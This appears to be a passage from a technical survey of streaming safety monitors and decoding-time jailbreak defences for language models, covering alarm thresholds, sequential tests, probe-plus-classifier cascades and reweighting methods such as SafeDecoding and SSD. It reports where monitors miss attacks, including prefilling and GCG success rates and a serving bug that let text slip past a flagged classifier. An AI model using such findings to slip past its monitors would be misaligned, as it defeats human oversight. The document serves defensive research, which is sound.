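Waiting for more scores can also mean missing a short harmful answer. If a user asks the cinema chatbot who sank the ship, it can give away the ending with "Her brother." That answer is three tokens long, so a rule that needs five high scores can never fire on it. Lenin and colleagues point out that benchmarks hide this problem. Very short harmful answers are rare in most test sets, so rules with long runs or wide averages still perform well.

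For the English version of HaloGuard 2.0, they therefore considered only rules that can fire on a harmful answer of one to three tokens. The rule they chose has two parts:

τ = min { t : pₜ ≥ 0.975, or both pₜ₋₁ and pₜ ≥ 0.70 },

where pₜ is the guard's probability that the answer so far is unsafe. If the scores run 0.30, 0.78, 0.55, 0.72, 0.81, the lone 0.78 has no effect and the alarm comes at the fifth token. A score of 0.98 would set it off at once. The first part is meant for short, blunt compliance and the second for answers that drift into harm. Once the rule fires, the verdict stays unsafe whatever follows.

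Lenin and colleagues picked the two thresholds by searching a grid on the same six benchmarks they report, which inflates the result. To measure this effect, they chose thresholds on half of each benchmark and tested on the other half. Average F1 dropped only from 83.6 to 83.3. Choosing separate thresholds for each benchmark would have added about three points, but a live guard can't identify which benchmark a request resembles.

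Over all six benchmarks, the guard flagged 14.3% of safe answers and missed 19.5% of unsafe ones. These rates varied a lot between benchmarks, even with the same two thresholds. On WildGuardTest it flagged 4.9% of safe answers and missed 30.1% of unsafe ones, while on Aegis 2.0 it flagged 27.0% and missed 7.9%. An operator therefore can't assume that a false alarm rate measured on someone else's test data will hold on their own. The multilingual version uses a simpler rule that flags an answer after three scores in a row of at least 0.675, so it can't flag an answer of one or two tokens.

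#### Errors that no alarm rule can remove

Clustered misfires can occur when a guard responds to the prompt instead of the answer, as an early version of this guard appeared to do. Lenin and colleagues tested that version on 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The guard flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. A guard that based its flags on the answers, however inaccurately, should sometimes flag only the safe one. This guard never did, so Lenin and colleagues concluded that it was responding to the prompt. Its first alarm on the harmful answers typically came 40 tokens before the harm began.

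If the prompt alone raises the score, the score is high from the first token, so waiting for even ten high scores before raising the alarm doesn't prevent false alarms. Fixing this requires training. Lenin and colleagues wrote 106,043 more answers, pairing safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, trained a copy of the guard on them, and averaged the copy's weights with the original's. False alarms on the six benchmarks fell from 1,465 to 912.

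The averaging was a compromise between catching harm that begins partway through an answer and scoring well on the benchmarks. In an earlier round of the same work, the retrained copy alone caught 72.6% of this harm, while the averaged guard caught 47.6%. But the copy's average F1 on the benchmarks was 76.3, compared with 81.0 for the averaged guard. Operators who care most about stopping an answer early may prefer a guard closer to the copy.

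### Averaging the scores

Averaging suppresses an isolated spike without requiring a run of high scores. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic averages logits. The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and grows without limit as p approaches 1. During training, the probe's score at token t is

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16,

where zₜ is the logit for a single token. Suppose harmless tokens have a logit of −4. One freak reading of +10 lifts the average only to about −3.1, still far below zero. But if harm begins and every logit jumps to +4, the average doesn't rise above zero until the ninth harmful token. In live use, Cunningham and colleagues replace the window with an exponential moving average, which needs only one stored number instead of sixteen.

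The training is also designed for an alarm that can't be taken back. Each token's error is weighted in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ), so training concentrates on the stretch of each conversation where the probe rates harm as most likely. That stretch is the most likely to cause a false alarm in a harmless conversation and contains the clearest evidence in a harmful one. The probe therefore incurs almost no penalty for rating the harmless opening of a harmful conversation as harmless. On about 7,000 conversations from earlier attack tests, the probe with both averaging and weighting let through the fewest attacks, and the probe with neither let through the most.

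Anthropic's earlier streaming guard, from *Constitutional Classifiers*, handled the same issue more crudely. In one training option, the prediction at each token was the highest score up to that point, since a stopped answer stays stopped even if later scores would have been low. This improved performance.

### Accumulating evidence with a sequential test

A sequential test uses all the evidence so far, whereas a moving average drops evidence that falls outside its window. The test also has a limit on false alarms that holds however many checks the guard runs.

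The test compares two explanations of the scores s₁ … sₜ:

Mₜ = P(s₁ … sₜ | unsafe answer) / P(s₁ … sₜ | safe answer).

This is the likelihood ratio, which starts at 1 and rises when the scores are more typical of unsafe answers than of safe ones. If the answer is safe, the ratio's expected value after the next check equals its current value. The likelihood ratio is an example of an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the answer is safe, no matter when checking stops.

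Ville's inequality then says that for a safe answer

P( Mₜ ever reaches 1/α ) ≤ α.

A guard that raises the alarm when the ratio reaches 1/α will stop at most a share α of safe answers, whether it checks 25 times or 500. The same reasoning applies to a gambler who starts with £1, plays only fair games and can't borrow. Their chance of ever holding £100 is at most 1%, however long they play, because otherwise they could stop at £100 and end up with more than £1 on average. The scores needn't be independent, provided that the two probabilities account for the dependence between them.

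For α = 0.01, the threshold is 100. Suppose every check produces a score that is twice as likely in an unsafe answer as in a safe one. The ratio then doubles with each check (2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128) and passes the threshold at the seventh, which raises the alarm. A threshold on individual scores might never trigger it, because each score alone is weak evidence.

The catch is that nobody knows the two probabilities, so the guard has to estimate their ratio. A method called e-valuator, which Schirmer and colleagues tested, trains a classifier for each step to predict from the scores so far whether the whole answer is safe. If f is the predicted probability of "safe" and π is the share of safe answers in the training data, the estimated ratio is

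M̂ₜ = ((1 − f) / f) · (π / (1 − π)).

If 90% of the training answers were safe and the classifier now gives this one a chance f = 50% of being safe, the ratio is 9, because the odds that the answer is unsafe have risen from 1:9 to 1:1. For the ratio to reach 100, f has to drop to about 8%. Ville's inequality holds exactly only for the true ratio, so the limit on false alarms depends on how accurate the estimated ratio is.

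### A single threshold, set on whole answers

A much simpler fix is to keep one fixed threshold and choose it by counting false alarms per answer instead of per check. The operator runs the guard over n harmless answers and records each answer's highest risk score. The false alarm rate of any threshold is then the share of answers whose highest score crosses it. This rate already accounts for repeated checks and clustering, so neither needs a formula.

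Schirmer and colleagues tested two versions. Conformal risk control (CRC) takes the most sensitive threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where k is the number of harmless answers flagged and ε the permitted false alarm rate. With 199 harmless answers and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag at most nine of them. This keeps the false alarm rate within the limit on average, over all the sets of answers the operator might have happened to collect. The second version, UCB, uses an upper confidence bound to guarantee the limit for all but a small share of those sets, and so has to choose a stricter threshold.

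They compared these with two forms of e-valuator, giving all four monitors the same scores and the same calibration data.

| Rule | Raises the alarm when | Limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| CRC | A score crosses a fixed threshold | Holds on average over calibration sets |
| UCB | A score crosses a stricter fixed threshold | Holds for nearly all calibration sets |
| E-valuator, anytime | The estimated ratio reaches 1/α | Holds at any length if the ratio is exact |
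| E-valuator, PAC | The estimated ratio reaches a threshold fitted to safe answers | Holds for nearly all calibration sets |

On FineHarm, the scores came from the 1.5-billion-parameter Streaming Content Monitor, which Li and colleagues had trained on the same dataset. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful answers, and the two simple thresholds caught the most. In a second test, the guard model Llama Guard scored each turn in a collection of multi-turn attacks on an Anthropic model. The PAC version of e-valuator caught the most attacks, but its share stayed below 80%. On mathematics problems, where the task was to catch wrong solutions, the anytime version caught the most at strict settings, partly by exceeding its false-alarm limit for one of the two models tested.

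The simple thresholds raised the alarm earlier in all three tests. But the measured delay covers only the answers that a monitor catches, so a monitor that catches difficult cases late will look slower than one that misses them. On FineHarm, though, the simple thresholds were both earlier and more sensitive, so the extra complexity brought no benefit, at least on that test.

The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of rule. With a false alarm limit of 30%, all four rules caught over 90% of wrong solutions to the mathematics problems when the scores came from a trained verifier, but only about 50% when Schirmer and colleagues used the model's own token probabilities instead.

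A threshold calibrated on 200-token answers can raise more false alarms on 2,000-token answers, because longer answers have more scores that could cross it. A threshold based on Ville's inequality doesn't have this problem. The calibration guarantee, like C-SafeGen's certificate, also covers only cases that resemble the calibration set. This is tolerable for false alarms, since ordinary users aren't trying to set off the guard. CRC and UCB, unlike e-valuator, can also use calibration to limit the share of missed attacks, but that limit is less reliable because attackers change their methods.

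### CUSUM: forgetting the harmless part

The likelihood ratio in a sequential test compares an answer that is unsafe as a whole with one that is safe as a whole, so it works badly if the harm starts late. Suppose the cinema chatbot's first four checks each halve the ratio, because the text about the cast looks harmless, and every later check doubles it. After four checks the ratio is 1/16, and it takes 11 doublings to pass 100, so the alarm comes at check 15. After 60 harmless checks, it would take 67 doublings.

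CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from industrial quality control that avoids this. It adds up the logarithm of the evidence but never lets the total drop below zero:

Sₜ = max( 0, Sₜ₋₁ + log [ p₁(Xₜ) / p₀(Xₜ) ] ), with an alarm when Sₜ ≥ h.

Here Xₜ is what the guard measures at token t, and p₁ and p₀ give the probability of that measurement after and before the onset. In the example, the total stays at zero through the harmless opening, however long that is. With the same threshold of 100 (h = ln 100), the alarm comes seven checks after the onset.

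The drawback is a weaker guarantee against false alarms. A sequential test with a threshold of 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm on a safe answer. CUSUM with the same threshold guarantees only that false alarms are about 100 checks apart on average, so one is almost certain in a long enough answer.

#### How delay trades against false alarms

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* applies CUSUM to the point where a model starts to invent facts. If false alarms come γ tokens apart on average, the shortest average delay that any detector can achieve is approximately

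ln γ / D,

where D is the average evidence that each token after the onset provides. In this study, D was about 3.5 (in natural-logarithm units), which for γ = 100 gives the minimum of 1.3 tokens. Because of the logarithm, fewer false alarms cost surprisingly little delay. The answers averaged about 120 tokens, so γ = 100 would mean roughly one false alarm per answer, which no chatbot operator would accept. Limiting false alarms to 1% of answers requires γ of about 12,000, and the minimum delay rises only to 2.7 tokens.

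Real detectors came nowhere near the minimum, even with γ = 100.

| Detector | Onsets caught | Average delay when caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, each token separately | 31% | 30.8 tokens |
| Nonlinear classifier, each token separately | 40% | 17.9 tokens |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 24% | 11.5 tokens |

The recurrent network, which carries a memory from token to token, was the fastest but detected the fewest onsets. Counting each miss as the longest possible delay raises these detectors' average delays to between 56 and 66 tokens.

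Most of the reduction in delay came from better scores. Replacing the linear classifier with the nonlinear one cut the delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding CUSUM to the nonlinear classifier cut it by another 4.5. The network's memory accounted for the remaining 1.9 tokens, which is within the margin of error. The network's scores conveyed only 0.78 of the 3.5 available units of evidence per token, and rescaling them can't change that.

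The numbers can't carry over directly to jailbreaks, because the invented passages in this data averaged only about 11 tokens. A harmful set of instructions may run for hundreds, which gives a detector much more time to accumulate evidence. But the formula applies to any guard that watches for a change, and it is consistent with the tests by Schirmer and colleagues, in which better scores helped more than a cleverer alarm rule.

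### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

When the base rate of attacks is low, even an excellent alarm rule can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a monitor flags 95% of attacks and 1% of harmless requests. In a million requests, it would catch 95 of the 100 attacks and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only 0.94% of its 10,094 alarms would be real.

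A second, more careful judge can sort the real alarms from the false ones. Suppose it has the same error rates as the monitor but makes its errors independently. It confirms 90 of the 95 real alarms and about 100 of the false ones, so nearly half of the final refusals are justified. The judge reads only the flagged 1% of the traffic. If it uses 100 times as much compute per reading as the monitor, the two together use about 2% of the compute needed for the judge to read everything.

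This arrangement catches fewer attacks than the monitor alone because both stages have to flag an attack. Here, detection drops from 95% to 90%. The first stage should therefore have a low threshold, since an attack it misses never reaches the second stage, while its false alarms waste some computation but don't bother users.

The second stage is also more useful when its errors are independent of the first stage's. If both flag the same harmless chemistry questions, the second won't filter out the first one's false alarms.

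### Probes as a first filter

A probe on hidden states suits the first stage because it takes almost no compute. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious damage, such as requests for medical advice. Detecting such conversations is much the same problem as detecting jailbreaks. The probes were about as accurate as monitors built on language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and used around a millionth of the compute.

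Neither the probes nor the language-model monitors were accurate enough to work alone. With false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best monitor detected 55%. Detection was much better with false alarms at 20% to 40%, which is far too high for a guard that refuses requests but acceptable for a filter that only flags conversations for a second reading.

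McKenzie and colleagues then combined the two kinds of monitor. They ranked conversations by probe score, sent those closest to the middle of the ranking to a language model, and averaged the two scores. With the same computing budget, the combination beat either monitor alone. Combining them helped even when the language model was weaker than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

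That way of choosing what to send on depends on the test data. Half of that data was high-stakes, so the probe was least certain about requests in the middle of the ranking. If only one request in 10,000 is an attack, the requests in the middle are ordinary and the doubtful cases are all near the top, so a jailbreak monitor should send on the highest scores instead.

### Two-stage monitoring at Anthropic

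Anthropic's systems for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons use the highest scores in this way, but the company's first design needed more computation. That design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, has one classifier for the prompt and another that scores every token of the answer and stops the answer when a score crosses a threshold. In automated tests, the protected model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. It also refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and needed 23.7% more computation than the unprotected model.

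Cunningham and colleagues later found that some attacks got past both classifiers because the answer looked harmless without the prompt. They replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt. It was more robust but took 50% more compute to run than the pair.

To reduce the computation, they put a classifier a third of the size in front of it, which passed about 10% of the traffic to the larger one. The system still needed considerable computation, and 77% of it came from the small classifier, because it read every conversation. The next version replaced the small classifier with a probe. They estimate that a probe that reads all the layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate guard model with four billion parameters.

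In the final system, the probe follows every conversation as the model writes. When its score passes a threshold, a larger classifier reads the exchange, and the decision rests on both:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

A low classifier score can therefore outweigh a mildly high probe score, but only a very low one can outweigh a very high probe score. If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the result is −0.25, which leans towards harmless. With a probe logit of 4, the same classifier logit would give 0.85, which leans towards harmful. Combining the scores works well because the probe and the classifier make fairly different errors. Their rankings of attack attempts agreed less than those of two separate classifiers.

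Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month, starting in December 2025. The probe sent 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. The second stage cleared more than 99% of the conversations the probe sent it, much as the base-rate arithmetic would suggest.

The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

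| System | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The two-stage system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. Part of that saving comes from newer models and more efficient software. Updating the large classifier alone had already cut its compute to a third.

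The evidence on refusals is weaker than the headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the original system's 0.38%, but their own rebuilt version of that system refused only 0.073% of requests. The probe also led to slightly more refusals than the small classifier it replaced. Nobody labelled the refused requests, so some of the 0.05% may have been real attacks.

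The claim that the final system is the most robust is based on testers finding only one vulnerability in it. If its true vulnerability rate were the same as that of the system with two classifiers, testers would have found one or none in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time. The systems also protected different models. It is safer to conclude that the probe let monitoring use far less compute with no visible loss of protection. In about 1,700 hours of trying, nobody found an attack on the final system that answered all eight questions in comparable detail. Experts working outside the reward programme did find such attacks on the version with two classifiers, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

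According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also monitors in two stages, but its first stage filters by topic. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, for instance. If it does, a second classifier that uses more compute checks whether the conversation is dangerous. A disguised request may be less likely to get past a topic filter than a jailbreak filter, but the topic filter also sends all harmless biology conversations, including students' homework, to the second stage.

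An alarm also has to reach the software that sends the text. When Anthropic invited outsiders to attack an early prototype of the original system, one participant found what seemed to be a jailbreak that worked on every question. The cause was a fault in the serving software, which could send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

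## Switching SafeDecoding-style reweighting on and off

An alarm can switch on a milder action than ending the answer, such as SafeDecoding's token reweighting, which normally covers the first two tokens of every answer. If a detector triggered the reweighting instead, the defence could leave harmless answers unchanged and intervene late when an answer turns harmful after a safe opening. But it could also miss attacks that the fixed two-token window would have stopped.

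### Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding

Wang and colleagues published Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD) in August 2025. Its risk signal comes from speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a large model. A small model drafts the next few tokens (three in SSD), and the large model checks them in a single pass instead of generating them one by one. The program keeps the tokens before the first one that fails the check, replaces the failed token and starts a new draft.

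In SSD, the small model that drafts tokens is also the safety expert. Wang and colleagues trained the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama with Qi and colleagues' method to break off harmful answers midway. The large model stays unchanged and only has to share the small model's vocabulary. At every token, SSD combines the two models' probabilities with SafeDecoding's formula and accepts the drafted token if it matches the one picked from the combined probabilities.

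On a harmless request, both models try to help, so they mostly agree. On a jailbreak, the large model tends to comply while the expert drafts a refusal, so SSD rejects more of the draft. SSD divides the answer into bins of seven tokens and calculates a match ratio for each:

β = (drafted tokens accepted in the bin) / 7.

The match ratio determines which of two schemes SSD uses for the next seven tokens. The utility scheme picks from tokens that both models rank highly, with weak expert influence (α = 0.3 for the Llama models). If none of the large model's top few choices is on that shared list, the scheme uses the large model's top ten instead. The safety scheme picks from the top ten tokens of either model, with α = 0.8.

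Suppose the cinema chatbot is about to give away an ending. The large model gives "The" a probability of 0.9 and "Unfortunately" almost none, while the expert gives "The" 0.1 and "Unfortunately" 0.5. The utility scheme drops "Unfortunately" because the large model ranks it too low. The safety scheme keeps it and gives it a value of 0.40, compared with 0.26 for "The", so the answer shifts toward a refusal.

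#### The switching rule

Every answer starts in the utility scheme, with a threshold of 0.6. If the match ratio of a bin is below the threshold, SSD uses the safety scheme for the next bin, and otherwise it uses the utility scheme. Each time the scheme stays the same, the threshold drops by 0.1. When the scheme changes, the threshold goes back to 0.6. (The paper's pseudocode has the comparison the wrong way round, but its text and diagram both link a low ratio to the safety scheme.)

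Wang and colleagues lower the threshold because the two models agree more as the answer gets longer. If an answer stays in the utility scheme, the rule soon becomes very hard to trigger.

| Answer tokens | Threshold | Accepted tokens, out of 7, that trigger the safety scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 0.6 | 4 or fewer |
| 8–14 | 0.5 | 3 or fewer |
| 15–21 | 0.4 | 2 or fewer |
| 22–28 | 0.3 | 2 or fewer |
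| 29–35 | 0.2 | 1 or none |
| 36–42 | 0.1 | None |
| 43 onwards | 0 | None, and only if a tie counts |

In the cinema example, the ending begins at token 61, after the threshold has reached zero. With these settings, SSD would almost certainly stay in the utility scheme. Its switch therefore works mainly as an early trigger with a longer window than SafeDecoding's. This conclusion rests on the published settings, because Wang and colleagues didn't test answers that turn harmful after a long harmless opening.

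#### Results against SafeDecoding

Most of their safety tests prefilled the start of a harmful answer. Each cell below gives the results with no defence, SafeDecoding and SSD, in that order. The maths score measures how much the model's solutions to school maths problems overlap with reference solutions.

| Measure | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, 20 tokens prefilled | 34% / 35% / 6% | 32% / 31% / 5% | 69% / 69% / 10% |
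| ASR, PAIR | 4% / 4% / 4% | 4% / 4% / 2% | 80% / 4% / 18% |
| ASR, GCG | 20% / 0% / 6% | 2% / 0% / 0% | 86% / 0% / 10% |
| Helpfulness (1 to 5) | 4.15 / 3.87 / 4.08 | 4.40 / 4.16 / 4.36 | 4.12 / 3.95 / 3.98 |
| Maths score | 15.9 / 14.6 / 13.7 | 32.3 / 31.5 / 26.5 | 24.6 / 15.5 / 22.4 |
| Relative time per token | 1 / 1.03 / 0.89 | 1 / 1.02 / 0.71 | 1 / 1.07 / 0.92 |

SSD works far better than SafeDecoding when the answer has already begun with harmful text, but worse against ordinary jailbreaks on Vicuna. SSD also caused fewer unnecessary refusals. On XSTest, Llama-2-7B refused 20.0% of harmless requests without a defence, 20.8% with SSD and 28.4% with SafeDecoding.

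SSD defended less well against prefilling attacks when another team repeated the test. Shen and colleagues ran it on Vicuna and measured an attack success rate of 26% to 32% after 10 to 40 prefilled harmful tokens, compared with 10% to 15% in the original paper.

None of this isolates the effect of the switch, because SSD also uses a different expert from SafeDecoding and reweights every token of the answer, even in the utility scheme. Wang and colleagues did show that a single scheme with the small expert couldn't combine good maths scores with resistance to prefilling on Llama-2-13B, whatever the value of α. But they didn't try the obvious alternative of using the safety scheme for a fixed number of tokens at the start of every answer and the utility scheme afterwards.

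Their only ablation varies the two values of α. Raising α in the utility scheme from 0.3 to 0.6 increased the prefilling ASR on Llama-2-7B to 8.2%, from either 4.5% or 5.8% (the paper gives both figures for the default setting). Wang and colleagues suggest that a stronger expert influence also raises the match ratio, because the combined probabilities move closer to the expert's and SSD accepts more of the draft. The stronger intervention would then make the safety scheme switch on less often. The ASR of GCG fell from 6% to 2%, but on 50 prompts that is a difference of two attacks.

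SSD's safety improvement probably comes from the reweighting rather than the drafting. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) compared ordinary greedy speculative decoding with the large model alone on four safety benchmarks and found no detectable difference, even with draft models chosen to be adversarial.

### When disagreement reflects skill

A small model and a large one also disagree for reasons unrelated to safety. *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding* (2026) points out that acceptance falls when the two models are poorly matched, and that an attacker can lower it on purpose to slow a system down. In SSD, a low match ratio also affects how the models are weighted. If TinyLlama drafts a wrong step in a maths problem, SSD rejects it, the match ratio falls, and the safety scheme then gives TinyLlama more weight even though it made the mistake.

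This could explain why SSD lowered Llama-2-13B's maths score by almost six points while SafeDecoding lowered it by less than one. This is an inference, because Wang and colleagues don't report how often the safety scheme was active during maths problems, and the utility scheme also mixes in the weaker model, which could itself lower the score. They found that the average match ratio differed clearly between maths problems and harmful requests, especially at the start of the answer. A harder test would compare harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subjects.

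Wang and colleagues suspect that SSD did worse on Vicuna because Vicuna and TinyLlama have different conversational styles, but they did not test this.

### SecDecoding: a graded trigger

*SecDecoding* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removed most of the difference in skill by comparing an ordinary small model with a copy trained to refuse 36 harmful prompts and to answer 18 harmless ones as before. The large model that writes the answer isn't part of the comparison, so a gap between the small models mostly reflects the refusal training.

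At token t, SecDecoding adds up how far the two small models' probabilities differ on a list of safety tokens, such as "sorry", "cannot" and "illegal". It skips tokens that both models consider very unlikely. The total, dₜ, sets the strength of the intervention:

αₜ = 10 · (1 − e^(−10dₜ)) · e^(−0.05(t − 1)).

The large model's raw scores z then become

z + αₜ · (z_expert − z_base),

where z_expert and z_base are the raw scores of the two small models. SecDecoding has no threshold that turns the intervention on. A small disagreement leads to a small adjustment and a large one to a large adjustment, but the last factor in αₜ shrinks both as the answer gets longer.

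| Disagreement dₜ | Token 1 | Token 21 | Token 61 | Token 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.8 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 9.9 | 3.7 | 0.49 | 0.0005 |

When the cinema chatbot reaches the ending at token 61, the adjustment has only a twentieth of its initial strength, even if the small models disagree strongly. If the expert's raw score for a word is 4 above the base model's, the adjustment multiplies that word's odds by about 7 at token 61, but by only 1.002 at token 200. SecDecoding also switches off for the rest of the answer once αₜ drops below one in a million, which can happen early if both small models assign low probabilities to all safety tokens. When SecDecoding acts therefore still depends largely on position, as it does in SafeDecoding.

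In tests with four kinds of attack, the disagreement faded over the first ten tokens. Wang, Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the intervention had made the answer safe. That is plausible, because two models given the same opening, "I'm sorry", will predict similar next words. But the small models might also agree after a compliant opening, since the refusal training mostly changes the first words of an answer. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to track the disagreement with the intervention turned off.

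SecDecoding did much better than SafeDecoding on the largest models. The ASR figures below are averages over seven attacks. All the models except Qwen2-7B are uncensored versions.

| Model | No defence | SafeDecoding | SecDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 68% | 13% | 1% |
| Qwen2-72B | 88% | 79% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90% | 71% | 12% |

These figures come from searching only the first 32 tokens of each answer for refusal phrases, so they don't cover later tokens, where SecDecoding is weakest.

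SecDecoding had little effect on harmless requests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.3 without a defence, 63.6 with SecDecoding and 23.4 with SafeDecoding. MMLU is an unusually hard test for SafeDecoding because each answer is a single letter, which falls entirely inside the method's fixed window. On Just-Eval's open-ended questions, the average scores were about 4.4, 4.2 and 2.7 out of 5, in the same order. When the small expert also drafted tokens for the large model, SecDecoding ran 1.5 times as fast as the undefended Qwen2-72B and as fast as the undefended Llama-3.3-70B.

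Wang, Liu and colleagues tried different constants in the formula but didn't test a version with a fixed strength, so we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement comes from adjusting the intervention's strength and how much comes from the pair of small models.

### When the detector misses

The clearest evidence on gating comes from *SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which can apply the same reweighting with or without a detector. It uses a classifier on the model's last layer to sort requests into harmful, harmless and uncertain. Harmful requests get a fixed refusal, while uncertain ones get SafeDecoding-style reweighting for the first two generated tokens.

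They tested several versions on Llama-3-8B with 10 tokens of a harmful answer prefilled. Without a defence, the attack success rate (ASR) was 81.5%. Reweighting the first two tokens of every answer lowered it to 5.8%. When only requests classified as harmful got the reweighting and the original model answered the rest, the ASR was 38.0%, because the classifier had labelled many attacks as harmless. The same change raised the ASR of DeepInception from zero to 8.6%. The full system avoids most of these failures by having the expert answer the requests classified as harmless, which lowered the prefilling ASR to 3.3%.

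The classifier was also sensitive to its threshold, the minimum gap between the probabilities of "safe" and "harmful" needed to classify a request as harmless. On Qwen2.5-7B, it classified 152 of 160 ordinary requests as harmless at a threshold of 0.7, but only one at 0.8. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 increased the number of GCG attacks classified as harmless from 2 to 18 out of 100.

A second switch in the same system mattered much less. For the two reweighted tokens, the system uses only the expert's probabilities if the two models' probabilities are very dissimilar. Disabling this switch raised the ASR after 10 prefilled tokens from 2.1% to only 3.9%, and left the ASR of GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN at zero. Using the expert alone changes little because the normal mixture already gives it 80% of the weight.

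#### A gate that accumulates disagreement

Shen and colleagues varied the trigger more directly. At each token, their method measures Iₜ, the total variation distance between the original model's probabilities and those of a small expert. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, and it ranges from 0 to 1. It is closely related to the match ratio because, as *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) notes, the usual sampling version of speculative decoding accepts a drafted token with probability 1 minus this distance.

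The gate accumulates the disagreement while letting old evidence fade:

vₜ = λ · vₜ₋₁ + Iₜ, with λ between 0 and 1.

When vₜ reaches a threshold, the method reweights only that token and resets v. If λ is 0.5 and the disagreement stays at 0.6, v rises from 0.6 to 0.9 to 1.05, so with a threshold of 1 the method reweights every third token.

In the full method, the original model also rates the prompt before answering, and this rating sets α to 0.9 or 0.1 for the whole answer. If the model rates a disguised prompt too low, the reweighting may have little effect even when the gate turns it on. To compare gates, Shen and colleagues removed the rating and fixed α at 0.75. The ASRs below are for GCG on Vicuna, where the attack succeeded 96% of the time without a defence.

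| Gate | Threshold 1.0 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average | 96% | 16% | 0% |
| Momentum-based average | 86% | 32% | 6% |
| Accumulating gate | 4% | 0% | 0% |

With the moving average, the same action is useless at one threshold and stops every attack at another. At a threshold of 1, the gate almost never opens, because a moving average of numbers that are at most 1 practically never reaches 1. Shen and colleagues conclude that accumulating is the better rule, but their comparison is unfair because a running sum reaches any given threshold much sooner than an average does. A fair test would compare gates that open equally often on harmless answers, but the paper doesn't report how often they do.

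Selective reweighting preserved more of the model's skill. Llama-3.1-8B solved 81.5% of school maths problems without a defence, 78.8% with the full gated method, 69.1% with SSD and 68.7% with SafeDecoding. But selective reweighting didn't always improve the model's judgement of borderline requests. The same model's error rate on XSTest, counting both refused harmless requests and answered harmful ones, was 15.6% without a defence, 14.9% with SafeDecoding, 21.8% with the gated method and 31.6% with SSD.

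#### Testing the prompt, then fixing the opening

*Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi) makes the decision once, before the first token. For each prompt, it calculates two gradients, which are the directions in which training would change the model's weights to make it answer "Sure" or "Sorry". In some parts of the model, unsafe prompts produce gradients that resemble each other but not those of safe prompts. The method finds these parts using ten safe and ten unsafe examples, and flags a new prompt only if both its gradients are close enough to the unsafe pattern.

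If the method flags the prompt, it makes the response start with the first one or two tokens of a refusal, such as "Sorry, I can't", and the model continues from there. Otherwise the model answers as usual. The check delayed the first token by 13 to 18 milliseconds on three models. It also needs extra memory because it calculates gradients, which ordinary text generation doesn't do.

Switching the reweighting on and off led to far fewer refusals of harmless requests than SafeDecoding, but it missed more harmful ones. On XSTest, it flagged 3.3% of harmless requests and missed 9.0% of harmful ones, while SafeDecoding refused 45.1% and missed none. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user requests, it flagged 2.5% of harmless requests and missed 27.3% of harmful ones, while SafeDecoding refused 62.9% and missed 7.4%.

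Chiniya and colleagues report missed prompts as successful attacks, but their figures seem to leave out the model's own refusals. They report that 9.0% of the harmful XSTest requests succeeded against the defended model, while only 3.5% succeeded with ordinary greedy decoding and no defence. Adding refusals to some answers can't make the others more harmful. A missed prompt therefore only means that the fixed opening wasn't used, and the model may still refuse by itself.

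### Starting the reweighting late

SafeDecoding's expert learned to refuse from the first word, so its probabilities may be no safer than the original model's in the middle of a harmful paragraph. Switching on the reweighting there might not help, even if the trigger is perfectly timed.

Prefilling tests start the model's response with harmful text. SafeDecoding reweights the first tokens that the model itself generates, so in these tests it starts right after the supplied text, as if a trigger had switched it on there. Wang and colleagues found that it made almost no difference after 10, 20 or 40 harmful tokens, which gives some support to the idea that an expert trained only on opening refusals is of little use later in a response.

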